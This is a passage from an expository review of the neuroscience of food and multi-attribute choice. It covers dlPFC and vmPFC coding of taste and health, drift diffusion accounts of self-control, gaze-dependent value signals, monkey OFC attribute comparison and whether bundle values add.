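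The sum falls by 0.0243, of which 0.0119 comes from the lower weight on taste and 0.0124 from the higher weight on health. Either change alone would have left the sum positive, which still favors the food. The sum would have been 0.0163 − 0.0121 = 0.0042 if only the health weight had changed, and 0.0044 + 0.0003 = 0.0047 if only the taste weight had changed. An explanation of this kind of self-control therefore has to cover both changes. Part of the apparent change in weights may be a change in timing, since Maier and colleagues found that instructions to consider health also made it enter the decision earlier.

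Tusche and Hutcherson then searched small spheres of voxels throughout the brain, separately for each goal, to find where the attributes became easier or harder to decode. Health was easier to decode from right lateral prefrontal cortex when people focused on health, and taste was harder to decode from a nearby region. These changes matched the changes in the weights.

The same people had done another task an average of 16 months earlier, in which they chose how to divide money with an anonymous partner. Sometimes they chose naturally, and sometimes they focused on ethics or on the partner's feelings. The attributes were the person's own payoff, the partner's payoff and the fairness of the split. One patch of right dlPFC changed its coding of taste, health and the person's own payoff according to the goal. Coding of the partner's payoff changed with the goal in a similar way, but in different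 regions, which other research links to thinking about other people's minds.

The dlPFC patch seems to represent each attribute separately and adjust it to the goal, rather than represent only the option's overall value. A value signal could also have made each attribute easier to decode when it mattered more, because value depends mostly on taste in natural choices and mostly on health when people focus on health. Tusche and Hutcherson checked for this by training a decoder on one attribute and testing it on another. If dlPFC carried only value, a decoder trained on taste during natural choices should also have predicted health when people focused on health, but it did not. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this failure, because decoders mostly did work when the attribute stayed the same and only the goal changed.

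Differences between people supported the same conclusion. Patterns of dlPFC activity during food choices predicted how much a person's weights on taste and health shifted when she focused on health, with correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4. They also predicted how much less weight she had given her own payoff months earlier, when told to consider her partner or ethics. Patterns in vmPFC predicted none of these shifts.

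### Why did vmPFC stay the same?

Tusche and Hutcherson could decode all five attributes from vmPFC, but they found no sign that the coding of any of them depended on the goal. This is surprising if vmPFC contains the integrated value. Suppose a region carries only the weighted sum, and taste and health are uncorrelated and vary equally across foods. The correlation between the region's signal and the health ratings is then

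w_health / √(w_taste² + w_health²).

With the average weights, the size of the correlation for health should rise from about 0.02 in natural choices to 0.94 when people focus on health. The correlation for taste should fall from almost 1 to 0.34. Real changes would be smaller, because some people care about health without instructions and because fMRI is noisy. But a region that contained only the integrated value should still become a much better source of information about health and a much worse one about taste.

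vmPFC may hold the attributes before the brain weights them. Tusche and Hutcherson suggest that it may be an earlier stage in constructing value, with the dlPFC signals arising closer to the response. This would reverse the usual account, in which vmPFC holds the finished sum. Alternatively, vmPFC could contain both the separate attributes and their sum, and the decoder could rely mainly on the attributes.

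Alternatively, the coding may have changed too little for the experiment to detect. The researchers tested whether vmPFC represented an attribute by averaging decoding accuracy over the three goals, and tested whether the goal mattered by subtracting one goal's accuracy from another's. If the accuracies are equally noisy and their errors are independent, averaging divides the noise by √3 and subtraction multiplies it by √2, so the second test is about 2.4 times as noisy as the first.

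The vmPFC result also seems to conflict with that of Suzuki and colleagues, who could not decode any nutrient from medial OFC. Location may explain part of the difference, because Tusche and Hutcherson decoded all five attributes from a spot on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, above the orbital surface. The type of attribute probably matters too, since taste ratings, unlike protein ratings, may already be partial values. Taste was also much easier to decode than health. At a strict threshold, the taste cluster contained 1,097 voxels and extended beyond vmPFC, while the vmPFC cluster for health contained only six.

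The researchers found no sign that taste became harder to decode from vmPFC when people focused on health. Because people mostly chose by taste, the decoder's earlier success with taste could have come from detecting value, but then decoding taste should have become harder when they focused on health.

### Control or a difficult decision?

In *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* (2022), Hutcherson and Tusche offer a simpler explanation than self-control for the dieters' dlPFC activity. They argue that a region toward the back of dlPFC is more active when evidence takes longer to reach a threshold. Choosing the healthy food tends to be a slow decision for someone who cares mostly about taste, so it would make this region more active.

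To see why, take a woman whose weights are 1 for taste and 0.4 for health, and give her two choices equally often. In each, one food is tastier and the other is healthier:

- A brownie is 1 point tastier than a pear and 2 points less healthy, so the difference in value is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in favor of the brownie.
- A doughnut is 2 points tastier than toast and 1 point less healthy, so the difference is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 in favor of the doughnut.

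The first decision is close, so she often chooses the pear, but she rarely chooses the toast. Most of her healthy choices therefore come from the close decision, which takes longer. Her unhealthy choices include many quick decisions to eat the doughnut.

If her weight on health rises to 1.5, the pear beats the brownie by 2, while the doughnut beats the toast by only 0.5. Most of her healthy choices are then quick decisions for the pear, and most of her unhealthy choices come from the closer decision between the doughnut and the toast. The average decision times below come from a simple drift diffusion model with thresholds at 1 and −1 and a noise variance of 1 per second.

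| Weight on health | Healthy choices | Unhealthy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 seconds | 0.73 seconds |
| 1.5 | 0.58 seconds | 0.91 seconds |

Hutcherson and Tusche calculate the model's predicted brain activity by adding up the size of the accumulated evidence over the whole decision, so the model generally predicts more activity for slower decisions. They predicted that healthy choices would come with extra dlPFC activity only when taste and health conflict and taste has more weight. If dlPFC instead pushes people toward healthy choices, the extra activity should be at least as large when people deliberately focus on health.

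They tested this in 113 people who had chosen foods in earlier experiments, including the participants from the 2011 and 2018 studies. They used a part of left dlPFC that a separate analysis of the literature had linked to "inhibitory control", to avoid picking a region that happened to fit. When people chose naturally and the attributes conflicted, healthy choices produced more activity there than unhealthy ones. When people focused on health, the difference reversed slightly, but not significantly. The change between the two conditions was significant. Similarly, generous choices produced extra dlPFC activity only when people chose naturally.

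The results were similar in the part of dlPFC that Hare and colleagues had identified in their dieters. More activity during successful resistance is therefore poor evidence that this region changes the weights. The extra activity could occur only because resisting is a difficult decision for someone who prefers tasty food.

The accumulation account predicts more activity for unhealthy choices when one food is both tastier and healthier, but this difference was tiny and not significant. The region may also do something else that takes longer during difficult decisions. People could prepare to consider health before a whole block of choices, and comparing healthy with unhealthy choices within the block would miss this control because it would be present in both. In the 2011 experiment, two left lateral prefrontal areas were indeed more active during health blocks than natural ones.

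The 2022 results also do not overturn those from 2018, because the two concern different parts of dlPFC. Hutcherson and Tusche emphasize that the area where attribute coding changed with the goal lies farther forward. They cite other work in which the amount of gray matter in the forward area, but not the one behind it, was related to how well people regulated their choices. Brain stimulation provides some independent evidence that dlPFC helps set the weights. Maier and colleagues found that a current thought to inhibit left dlPFC increased the weight people put on taste, although such a current spreads too widely to show which part was responsible.

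### Changing the attribute instead of its weight

A label on a package might change how healthy a food seems rather than how much health matters. If a food is rated 0 on health, doubling the health weight from 0.4 to 0.8 doesn't change the food's value, because the weight is multiplied by 0. A label that raises the rating to +1 increases the value by 0.4 with the weight still at 0.4.

In *From attributes to value*, Javaheri, Doehring and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people while they rated 63 food products on healthiness, taste and willingness to pay. Participants rated every product once without a label and once with a green, yellow or red frame based on its Nutri-Score, a European nutrition grade. The frames affected all three ratings and increased activity in several regions, including vmPFC and dlPFC. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that the frames probably changed how people valued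 the attributes, rather than acting directly on overall value.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. A green frame could make yogurt seem healthier and therefore worth more. It could also make the yogurt more appealing in general, and people might then rate it as tastier and healthier because they like it. Both explanations predict changes in all three ratings. The brain analysis compared average activity with and without the frames, which does not measure how sensitive a region is to taste or health.

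Everyone also saw the products without frames first, so practice, boredom, growing hunger or slow drift in the scanner's signal could have contributed to the difference in brain activity. Showing half of the participants the frames first would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the frames, although people might then have remembered the colors.

### Attribute, sum or response

When instructions to consider health lead a woman to refuse chocolate, they could be changing any of three stages of processing in her brain. Her brain could represent the chocolate's taste more weakly, or its unhealthiness more strongly, before combining the two. It could represent both as before but combine them with different weights. Or it could compute the same sum as before, with that sum having less influence on her response.

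| Site of the change | Separate taste and health signals | Combined value signal | Influence of that value on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Change | Changes, because its inputs do | Stays the same |
| Sum | Stay the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Response | Stay the same | Stays the same | Changes |

Choices alone cannot show whether the brain has weakened its taste signal or given that signal less weight in the sum. Halving either one would halve the regression weight on taste.

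A change at the response needs an extra ingredient. Reducing the influence of a single value signal weakens taste and health equally, so it makes choices less consistent without making them healthier. There must also be another signal with a different mixture of attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vmPFC carries 1·taste + 0.4·health and dlPFC carries 0.2·taste + 1·health. If only vmPFC influences the choice, a chocolate bar rated +2 for taste and −2 for health is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If vmPFC provides 20% of the influence and dlPFC 80%, the bar is worth

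0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (0.4 − 2) = −1.04.

The woman now refuses it, although neither region has changed its valuation.

*Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* provides some evidence that people's goals change how much vmPFC activity influences their choices. This activity remained sensitive to taste under every goal, but how well it predicted choices differed between goals (p = 0.04). The analysis controlled for each person's taste and health ratings, so differences in how people used the ratings do not fully explain the change. Activity in both vmPFC and dlPFC also changed in some ways that fit the goal, more reliably in dlPFC. Goals may therefore change both the signals themselves and their influence on choice.

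The most recent evidence suggests that instructions do change vmPFC's sensitivity to health, but not to taste. Bachman, Janet and colleagues (2026), in *The unique neural circuits underlying top-down and bottom-up motivated self-control*, scanned people in two sessions with different levels of hunger. In each session, people sometimes chose naturally and sometimes tried to regulate their choices. Regulation and being full both made health influence choices more and taste influence them less. In vmPFC, however, regulation increased sensitivity to health without affecting taste, while being full weakened the taste signal without affecting health. These are interim results from 32 of a planned 50 people, presented as a conference abstract.

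These results conflict with the 2018 finding that goals had no detectable effect on vmPFC, even though Tusche and Hutcherson worked on both studies. But they agree with the 2011 experiment and the EEG study, in which the clearest change was also in health. Regression on average activity may detect this change more easily than decoding does.

If vmPFC responds more to health but no less to taste, its signal cannot fully explain the healthier choices. With the 2018 weights, raising the health weight alone left the tastier, less healthy food with a positive value of 0.0042, yet people focusing on health tended to refuse such foods. The weaker influence of taste must therefore have another source, which could be the taste signals that Tusche and Hutcherson found changing in lateral prefrontal cortex, a smaller influence of vmPFC on the response, or both. For health, a change in the sum itself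 is more plausible, although a scan could not distinguish this from a stronger health signal arriving in vmPFC.

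## Using gaze to tell whether attributes are combined or compared

A person can choose between two foods exactly as the weighted additive model predicts without working out what either is worth. So when we ask whether a goal changes the weighted sum of a food's attributes, we assume that the brain computes that sum.

As with the formula for choices between two foods, totaling each option and comparing the totals gives the same answer as comparing the options on one attribute at a time and adding up the weighted differences. If option A has attribute levels a1 and a2, and option B has b1 and b2, then

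(w1·a1 + w2·a2) − (w1·b1 + w2·b2) = w1·(a1 − b1) + w2·(a2 − b2).

The woman whose weights are 1 for taste and 0.4 for health is choosing between the chocolate bar (+2 for taste, −2 for health) and an apple (+1 and +2). If she totals each food's value first, the chocolate is worth 1.2 and the apple 1.8, so the apple wins by 0.6. If she compares the foods one attribute at a time, the chocolate gains 1 for being 1 point tastier and the apple gains 1.6 for being 4 points healthier, so the apple again wins by 0.6. The two methods agree for every pair of foods. If the same noise enters at the end, they also produce the same mistakes, so collecting more choices doesn't help show which method she uses.

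Multiplying the attributes doesn't help either. If a drink's value is its sweetness times the probability of getting it, drink A beats drink B when

log(sweetness A / sweetness B) + log(probability A / probability B) > 0,

which again compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

Choices can distinguish the methods if the comparer treats large and small differences differently. Suppose the woman ignores any taste difference of 1 point or less. A cookie is rated +2 for taste and 0 for health, a muffin +1 and +1, and a yogurt 0 and +2. Their totals are 2, 1.4 and 0.8, so a totaler prefers the cookie to the muffin and the muffin to the yogurt. The comparer's choices form a cycle, which no fixed set of totals can produce. She takes the muffin over the cookie because it is healthier and the taste difference is too small to count, the yogurt over the muffin for the same reason,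 and the cookie over the yogurt because the taste difference is 2 points and outweighs health.

Other nonlinear rules can go undetected. *Excitatory-inhibitory tone shapes decision strategies in a hierarchical neural network model* describes a simulated network that, in some settings, favors whichever attribute differs more between the options. With only two attributes and no noise, someone who used only the larger weighted difference would always pick the same food as someone who added both, because the larger of two opposing terms determines the sign of their sum. Many experiments on value integration vary only two attributes.

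Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the choices themselves. They can record neurons, make one of the two methods harder and look for extra errors, or track eye movements. Someone who combines each food's attributes into a total might look from one food's taste to the same food's health, while someone who compares the foods one attribute at a time might look from one food's taste to the other's. Eye tracking can only separate these patterns if taste and health are shown in different places on the screen, which they are not in a photograph of a chocolate bar.

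### Value signals that follow the eyes

People tend to choose what they have looked at longer. The *attentional drift diffusion model* explains this by discounting the option that a person is not looking at:

drift while looking at A = V_A − θ·V_B

drift while looking at B = θ·V_A − V_B

A θ of 1 means gaze makes no difference, and a θ of 0 means the option not being looked at doesn't count. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026) estimated θ for 20 people and found an average of 0.77, with a range from 0.55 to 1.25. At 0.77, the evidence moves toward the apple at a rate of 0.88 while the woman looks at the apple, but at 0.19 while she looks at the chocolate. The longer she looks at the chocolate, the more likely noise is to tip the decision toward it.

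Something similar seems to happen in vmPFC. Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2011), in *The Decision Value Computations in the vmPFC and Striatum*, scanned people choosing between two items. The experimenters controlled which item people looked at, so a habit of looking at the better item could not explain the results. Activity in vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with the value of the item a person was looking at minus the value of the other item. For the chocolate and the apple, the signal would be −0.6 when the woman looks at the chocolate and +0.6 when she looks at the apple.

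The algebra applies to brain signals as well as to comparisons of totals. The table shows what two kinds of neuron would signal as she considers each attribute of the food in front of her.

| She considers | Neuron that compares totals | Neuron that compares like attributes |
|---|---|---|
| The chocolate's taste | −0.6 | +1 |
| The chocolate's health | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| The apple's taste | +0.6 | −1 |
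| The apple's health | +0.6 | +1.6 |

If she spends equal time on taste and health while looking at the chocolate, a scanner too slow to separate the two moments will record the average of +1 and −1.6, which is −0.3. For the apple it will record +0.3. The scan would show a signal proportional to the difference in totals, even if no neuron encoded a total. The 2011 result is good evidence that attention changes the value signal, but it can't show whether the brain combines the attributes first.

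The result has also become less secure. Shevlin and colleagues slowed the decision down by having people choose between two "lotteries", each containing three to six snack foods with different probabilities. Every few seconds people saw one food drawn from each lottery for two seconds, and they kept drawing until they were ready to choose, after about six draws on average. This separated the value of the foods on the screen from the evidence built up over earlier draws. The researchers then weighted each food by how long the person had looked at it. With a food rated 7 on the left and one rated 3 on the right, someone who looks left 70% of the time gets a difference of

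0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4,

while someone who looks left only 30% of the time gets 2.1 − 2.1 = 0.

Shevlin and colleagues found no significant correlation between vmPFC activity and the gaze-weighted difference between the foods on the screen. The correlation with the unweighted difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). vmPFC activity did rise with the gaze-weighted evidence from earlier draws, although they had expected that signal in other regions. The signal was most consistent in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the frontal lobe. The study was small and was not a direct repeat of the 2011 experiment, since people looked wherever they liked and the analysis used the size of the difference rather than its sign.

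A study of people with brain damage gives another reason for caution. If the gaze-dependent signal in vmPFC makes people favor the things they look at, damage there should weaken that tendency. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, people with damage to different parts of the frontal lobe chose between artworks. Where they looked influenced the choices of every group, including the group with ventromedial damage. Damage to the dorsomedial part, higher on the inner wall of the lobe, strengthened this influence, but damage elsewhere in prefrontal cortex did not.

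Gaze is also an incomplete measure of attention, because people and monkeys can attend to things they are not looking at (covert attention). *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* recorded OFC neurons in monkeys that kept their eyes still while two reward cues were on the screen. Briefly rotating one cue drew attention to it. Of the 110 neurons that coded value, 43 responded differently depending on which cue rotated, and 40 of these responded more as they did to the rotated cue alone. In humans, *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making* (Li, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that covert attention weakens the link between where people look and what they choose.

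### Two bars for every drink

Perkins and Rich gave each attribute its own place on the screen so that they could use gaze to distinguish combining attributes from comparing them. Two monkeys chose between sugary drinks, each represented by a pair of colored bars. The left bar showed the drink's sweetness, and the right bar showed the probability of receiving it, from 30% to 70%. The monkey could look around for up to five seconds, and chose a drink by releasing a touch-sensitive bar while looking at that drink's colored bars. The monkeys completed 43 and 30 sessions, averaging more than 1,000 trials per session.

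Both attributes influenced the monkeys' choices, and a weighted additive model fitted those choices better than a model that multiplied the attributes. This is surprising, since sweetness should matter less when the drink is unlikely. The two make similar predictions in this task, but Perkins and Rich used simulated choices to show that their method could distinguish the models. The result leaves open whether the monkeys totaled each option's attributes or compared the options one attribute at a time.

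The colors of the bars helped to answer that. A tall blue bar meant a sweet drink, but a tall magenta bar meant one that was not sweet. Yellow and green bars used the same two rules for probability. When two bars follow the same rule, a monkey can compare or combine their heights by eye. When they follow opposite rules, it has to translate at least one of them first, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. The researchers could therefore make either totaling or comparing harder by changing which bars followed which rule.

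| Arrangement of the bars | Adding up one drink's attributes | Comparing like attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four bars follow one rule | Easy | Easy | Baseline |
| Sweetness bars follow one rule, probability bars the other | Harder | Easy | No detectable change |
| One drink's bars follow one rule, the other drink's bars the other | Easy | Harder | Lower |

The accuracy figures come from about 21,000 trials in which one drink was both sweeter and more likely, making it the better choice however the monkey weighted the two attributes. Both monkeys made more mistakes when the rules differed between the drinks, though in one animal the drop in accuracy from baseline was only borderline (p = 0.050). Across all trials, their choices were also less consistent when the rules differed. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* (Perkins, Gillis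 and Rich, 2024) had reported the same pattern in behavioral data collected from the same animals at least two years earlier.

The table slightly oversimplifies the logic. When each drink has its own rule, adding up one drink's bars is easy, but comparing the totals may not be, because a tall pair is good for one drink and bad for the other. A monkey that added heights before translating them into values would make mistakes there too. However, it should also struggle when sweetness and probability follow opposite rules, because it would be adding heights with opposite meanings. Neither monkey struggled with that arrangement. A monkey that translated every bar into a value before adding should find both mixed arrangements equally hard.

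A color preference is harder to rule out. Suppose a monkey adds up each drink's bars perfectly but slightly prefers blue and yellow bars to magenta and green ones. The preference cancels out when both drinks have the same colors, but when one is blue and yellow and the other is magenta and green, it biases the monkey toward the blue and yellow drink and causes mistakes. Perkins and colleagues reported that the bars' rules had only limited direct effects on choice, which counts against this explanation. But the drop in accuracy was also small, so a slight preference might still explain it.

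The eye movements also fit comparison. The monkeys' first shift of gaze was more often between the two drinks' sweetness bars, or between their probability bars, than between the two bars of a single drink, even though a drink's own bars were next to each other. Still, a monkey may not need to move its eyes to see a neighboring bar. When one drink was better on both attributes, the monkeys looked at it first 76.5% and 68.5% of the time, so they must have judged something about the drinks using peripheral vision.

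### Neurons that respond to a difference

Only about 10% of the 322 OFC neurons coded both attributes of the chosen drink at any given time, and 20–30% coded just one. If the OFC were comparing two totals, some neurons should also have coded both attributes of the rejected drink, but almost none did. Early in the decision, up to 20% of the neurons coded an attribute by whether it was the better or worse of the two on offer. Such a neuron might code the higher of the two sweetness levels, whichever drink the monkey went on to choose. About half a second later, most coding depended on which drink the monkey chose.

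None of this showed the neurons subtracting one attribute from another. That appeared only when Perkins and Rich lined up the recordings with the monkeys' eye movements. They used the first two fixations on trials that had at least two, and relabeled the four bars each time the eyes moved. If the monkey was looking at drink A's sweetness, the *partner* was A's probability and the *match* was B's sweetness. In simplified form, the regression was

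firing = c + β1·fixated + β2·partner + β3·match + β4·other.

A neuron that follows the total value of the drink being looked at should have β1 and β2 with the same sign. A neuron that compares the same attribute across drinks should have β1 and β3 with opposite signs, and β2 and β4 near zero.

The recordings are consistent with attributes being compared. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey's eyes landed on a bar, the number of neurons coding that bar and its match rose, but the number coding its partner did not. Firing usually increased with the value of the fixated bar and decreased with the value of its match. Neurons with a larger β1 also tended to have a more negative β3, with a correlation of −0.47 when the monkey looked at sweetness and −0.86 when it looked at probability. β1 and β2 were not related.

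The comparison also reversed when the monkeys moved their eyes. When a monkey looked from A's sweetness bar to B's, the average effect of A's sweetness on firing changed from positive to negative in both animals. This is expected if the neurons compare the fixated bar with the bar for the same attribute of the other option. The sign would not have changed if each neuron responded only to one drink or to one place on the screen.

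Monkeys look at good things first, so a neuron could seem to depend on gaze even if it didn't. To check this, Perkins and Rich simulated neurons that coded variables such as the chosen drink's sweetness but not gaze, and analyzed them using the monkeys' real eye movements. Fewer than 1.5% of the simulated neurons were classified as gaze-dependent. Shuffling the labels of the bars also removed the effect from the real data.

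These checks are convincing evidence that some OFC neurons compare like attributes. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the OFC does this "rather than" computing integrated values. At most about 10% of the neurons passed the threshold for any one gaze-dependent attribute at a time, which is similar to the share that coded both attributes of the chosen drink. Perkins and Rich suggest that this joint coding reflects the drink the monkey expects once it has decided, because it appeared later in the choice. That is plausible, but the joint coding could also appear late because integrating the attributes takes time.

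The gaze analysis also could not have detected a total that stays the same while the eyes move, because the researchers first removed any activity that the attributes of the chosen and rejected drinks could explain. This step isolated whatever changes with gaze, so the analysis is evidence only against totals that change with it.

The task may have encouraged comparison. Two sweetness bars that differ only in height are easy to compare, and the monkeys had years of practice. A person choosing between chocolate and an apple sees no taste bars, and chocolate and a book may share few attributes. Perkins and Rich acknowledge that such choices might need integrated values, and they point to stronger evidence that vmPFC compares totals. Even in the OFC, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found neurons that responded alike to equally preferred bundles of juice.

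### Competition at several levels

The brain could also compare attributes and whole options at the same time. In 2014, Hunt, Dolan and Behrens proposed a model of this kind in *Hierarchical competitions subserving multi-attribute choice*. In their experiment, people chose among three options, each combining a picture with an action. They had already learned the probability of reward for each picture and each action. In the model, the options first compete separately on pictures and on actions. The attribute with the clearer winner then gets more weight, and the results feed into a final competition between whole options.

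When the third option had a valuable picture, people relied less on pictures to choose between the other two options, and when it had a valuable action, they relied less on actions. If options competed only on their total values, a good third option might make people less accurate, but its picture should not affect their use of pictures more than their use of actions. A simpler model could reproduce these choices by rescaling each attribute before adding it to the total, but it predicted the wrong reaction times. The case for competition at several levels therefore depends partly on the reaction times.

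The researchers also scanned people while they chose, and two of the brain maps they later shared are based directly on the algebra. Let r be the chosen option's advantage over the best rejected option on the attribute more relevant to the choice, and i its advantage on the less relevant one. The map *Integrated value competition* (2016) shows where activity follows i + r, the difference in totals. The map *Attribute relevance competition* (2016) shows where it follows i − r. If r is 3 and i is −1 on one trial, and both are 1 on another, i + r is 2 on both trials, so a region that follows only totals should respond equally to them. But i − r is −4 on the first and 0 on the second. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold toward the back of the brain, followed the contrast between the attributes.

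vmPFC did not carry a simple difference in totals either. When the picture and the action favored different options, its activity reflected the chosen option's probability of reward on the more relevant attribute. Choosing which attribute to use may therefore be part of the decision, rather than a step that is complete before the decision starts. Shenhav, Straccia and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural mechanisms track evidence accumulation for selection of attention versus action*, studied this directly by scanning people who had to judge how much to attend to each of two changing attributes while also deciding how to respond.

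A 2018 experiment by Hunt and colleagues suggests why different laboratories find totals and comparisons in the same region. They showed monkeys the attributes of two options, one attribute at a time, while recording from three frontal regions. Activity in the OFC reflected a comparison guided by attention. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, reflected both the evidence building toward a decision and the action the monkey was about to take.

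OFC signals depended on the order in which the monkeys saw the attributes. Perkins and Rich point out that when the first two attributes were alike and came from different options, the OFC signals opposed each other, as in their own data. When the first two came from the same option, the OFC coded them in the same direction, as if adding them. Perkins and Rich suggest that the OFC combines attributes before a choice only while information about the other option is missing.

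If so, much of the human evidence for integration may come from the way researchers present the foods. A person who bids on one snack at a time has no second snack to compare it with, so they would naturally add up its attributes. The dieters in the 2009 study could compare each food with a reference food, but they had rated the reference as neutral on both taste and health. Subtracting zero from each attribute gives the same total as adding up the food's attributes alone, so neither design could have revealed attribute-by-attribute comparison.

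The response to Perkins and Rich has been mixed. In *Compare first, evaluate later*, a commentary on the paper, Hayden (2025) argues that the standard theory may have the order backwards. He writes that for 25 years the central dogma of neuroeconomics has been that the brain evaluates each option and then compares the values. If comparison comes first, the brain may not need to compute a total for each option, at least when the options share attributes.

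In *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk*, Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa (2026) recorded from the OFC of monkeys choosing among three drinks that varied in flavor, quantity and probability. An early account of the experiment, based on 1,466 cells from two monkeys, reported neurons that tracked the value of a single offer and combined its quantity with the animal's attitude to risk. A monkey would need such neurons to total each offer's value before choosing, but not if it only compared like attributes. Perkins and Rich could reply that comparisons between attributes correlate with overall value, so an analysis that ignores gaze can mistake one for the other. Recording the same neurons while a monkey chooses between drinks shown sometimes as separate bars and sometimes as single pictures would help show how much the results depend on the display.

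## Testing whether the whole is worth the sum of its parts

Even if a person works out a total value for each food before choosing, that total need not be a sum. A valuation is *additive* if each attribute contributes an amount that does not depend on the other attributes:

V = f1(a1) + f2(a2)

The weighted additive model is the special case in which each contribution is a straight line, w·a. Researchers can test additivity without knowing the weights by comparing four options that combine a low or a high level of each attribute. If the attributes add, then

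V(high, high) − V(low, high) = V(high, low) − V(low, low).

Diminishing returns are one reason value can depart from a weighted sum. A second scoop of ice cream, for example, usually adds less than the first. If returns diminish separately within each attribute, the contributions are nonlinear but still add, as when amounts a and b of two juices are together worth √a + √b. If returns diminish on the total, as in V = √(a + b), the contributions no longer add, because an attribute contributes less to a food that is already good.

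Attributes can also interact, so that one changes the effect of another. If a model weights the product taste × health by w_both, one more point of taste adds w_taste + w_both·health to a food's value. For example, if w_taste is 1 and w_both is 0.3, that point adds 0.4 to the value of a food rated −2 on health and 1.6 to that of a food rated +2.

In the most extreme case, the attributes mean nothing separately and only their combination matters. Suppose someone would pay these amounts for a snack:

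| | Fries | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | $4 | $0 |
| Chocolate sauce | $0 | $4 |

Each sauce is worth $2 on average, and so is each food. The best additive model therefore predicts $2 for all four snacks and explains none of the differences between them. If ketchup and fries count as +1 and chocolate sauce and ice cream as −1, a snack's value in dollars is 2 + 2·sauce·food. *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* uses the term *configural* evaluation for valuing the unique combination and *elemental* evaluation for aggregating the values of the separate attributes.

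Holding out a combination exposes the same failure. A researcher who assumes additivity and has prices for only the first three snacks will predict 0 + 0 − 4 = −$4 for chocolate sauce on ice cream. Held-out combinations can also reveal diminishing returns, because a straight line fitted to cheap bundles will overestimate the price of expensive ones.

A nonzero product term does not always mean that the attributes interact, because people may compress the scale when they report values. Suppose four foods have additive values of 1, 4, 4 and 7, but people report the square roots: 1, 2, 2 and 2.65. Improving an attribute then appears to add 1 to the worst food but only 0.65 to a better one. Squaring the reports would restore additivity. No rescaling of this kind could make the sauce example additive, because which sauce is better depends on the food. Such reversals are the clearest evidence against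 addition, and most experiments on snacks were not designed to produce them. The small, nonsignificant interaction that Lim and colleagues found between the look and meaning of T-shirts is therefore weak evidence about combinations of this kind.

### Bundles worth less than their contents

Nobody can buy an apple's healthiness by itself, so researchers have to infer what that healthiness is worth. Bundles of goods allow a more direct test, because people can put a price on each item.

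Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, asked 14 people to bid on foods, on consumer goods such as phone chargers and books, and on pairs of these items. On each of three days, every participant bid up to $20 on each of 20 single items, and then on all 210 possible pairs, including pairs of the same item.

The average bid was $3.34 for a single food and $3.30 for a single consumer good. Each item appeared in equally many pairs, so if values added, the average pair of foods would have been worth $6.68 and the average pair of consumer goods $6.60. People bid an average of $5.96 for the food pairs and $4.92 for the pairs of consumer goods.

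Cross and colleagues also fitted a line to the individual bids:

bundle = 0.83 + 0.73·v1 + 0.73·v2

Here v1 and v2 are a person's bids for the two items. For a $4 item and a $6 item, the line predicts

0.83 + 0.73 × 4 + 0.73 × 6 = $8.13,

rather than $10. It accounts for 78% of the variance in the bundle bids.

When the two items total less than about $3.07, the line predicts a bundle value above the sum of its parts, such as $2.29 for two $1 items. This is probably not a real bonus for cheap pairs. A straight line fitted to a curve will be too high at one end, and noise in the single-item bids flattens the slope and raises the intercept even if the true values add perfectly. Noise cannot explain the whole result, though, because it would not lower the average bundle bid below the average sum. The order of the task might have lowered the bundle bids, since people always bid on the single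 items first and may have been bored or less careful by the time they had priced 200 bundles.

The shortfall also depended on what was in the bundle. The table shows what the separate line for each kind of pair gives for two items worth $5 each.

| Kind of pair | Predicted bid |
|---|---|
| Two foods | $8.62 |
| A food and a consumer good | $7.87 |
| Two consumer goods | $7.20 |
| Two of the same item | $7.08 |

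Identical pairs lost the most value, as diminishing returns would predict, since a second identical phone charger is less useful than the first. But a snack doesn't satisfy a desire for a book, and such pairs still lost more than $2. Cross and colleagues suggest that people may have treated most of the items as substitutes, like tea and coffee. Because the experiment paired items at random, it probably included few natural complements, such as pasta and pasta sauce, which might be worth more together.

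A curve fitted the bids better than a line. The best model used *divisive normalization*, in which the brain divides a value by a total that includes it:

bundle = β0 + β1·(v1 + v2) / (σ + v1 + v2)

With invented settings of β0 = 0 and β1 = σ = 40, a pair whose single bids total $2 is worth $1.90, a pair totaling $10 is worth $8, and a pair totaling $20 is worth $13.33. Under this model, an item's contribution depends on its partner's value. Raising one item's value by $2 adds $1.58 to a pair that totaled $4 but only $1.06 to one that totaled $14.

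Cross and colleagues compared the models using BIC, a score that rewards good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The divisive model beat the linear model by 182 points, and a power model beat the linear model by 129. The power model applies a curve to each item's value separately, then adds the results. It has two more parameters than the divisive model, so the penalty could account for much of the 53-point gap between them. The bids are clear evidence that a pair is worth less than the sum of the two separate bids, but weaker evidence that an item loses more value beside a high-value item than beside a low-value one.

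### Fat and carbohydrate together

Some combinations are worth more than the weighted sum of their attributes. In 2018, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues scanned people while they bid on foods that were high in fat, high in carbohydrate, or high in both. The three groups were matched for familiarity, liking and calories. People bid more for the foods that combined fat and carbohydrate, and these foods produced stronger responses in reward-related areas, including the dorsal striatum and part of the thalamus.

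To see why this is a problem for the weighted sum, suppose each food has 120 calories from fat and carbohydrate. A fatty food is then worth 120·w_fat and a starchy one 120·w_carb. A food with half its calories from each is worth

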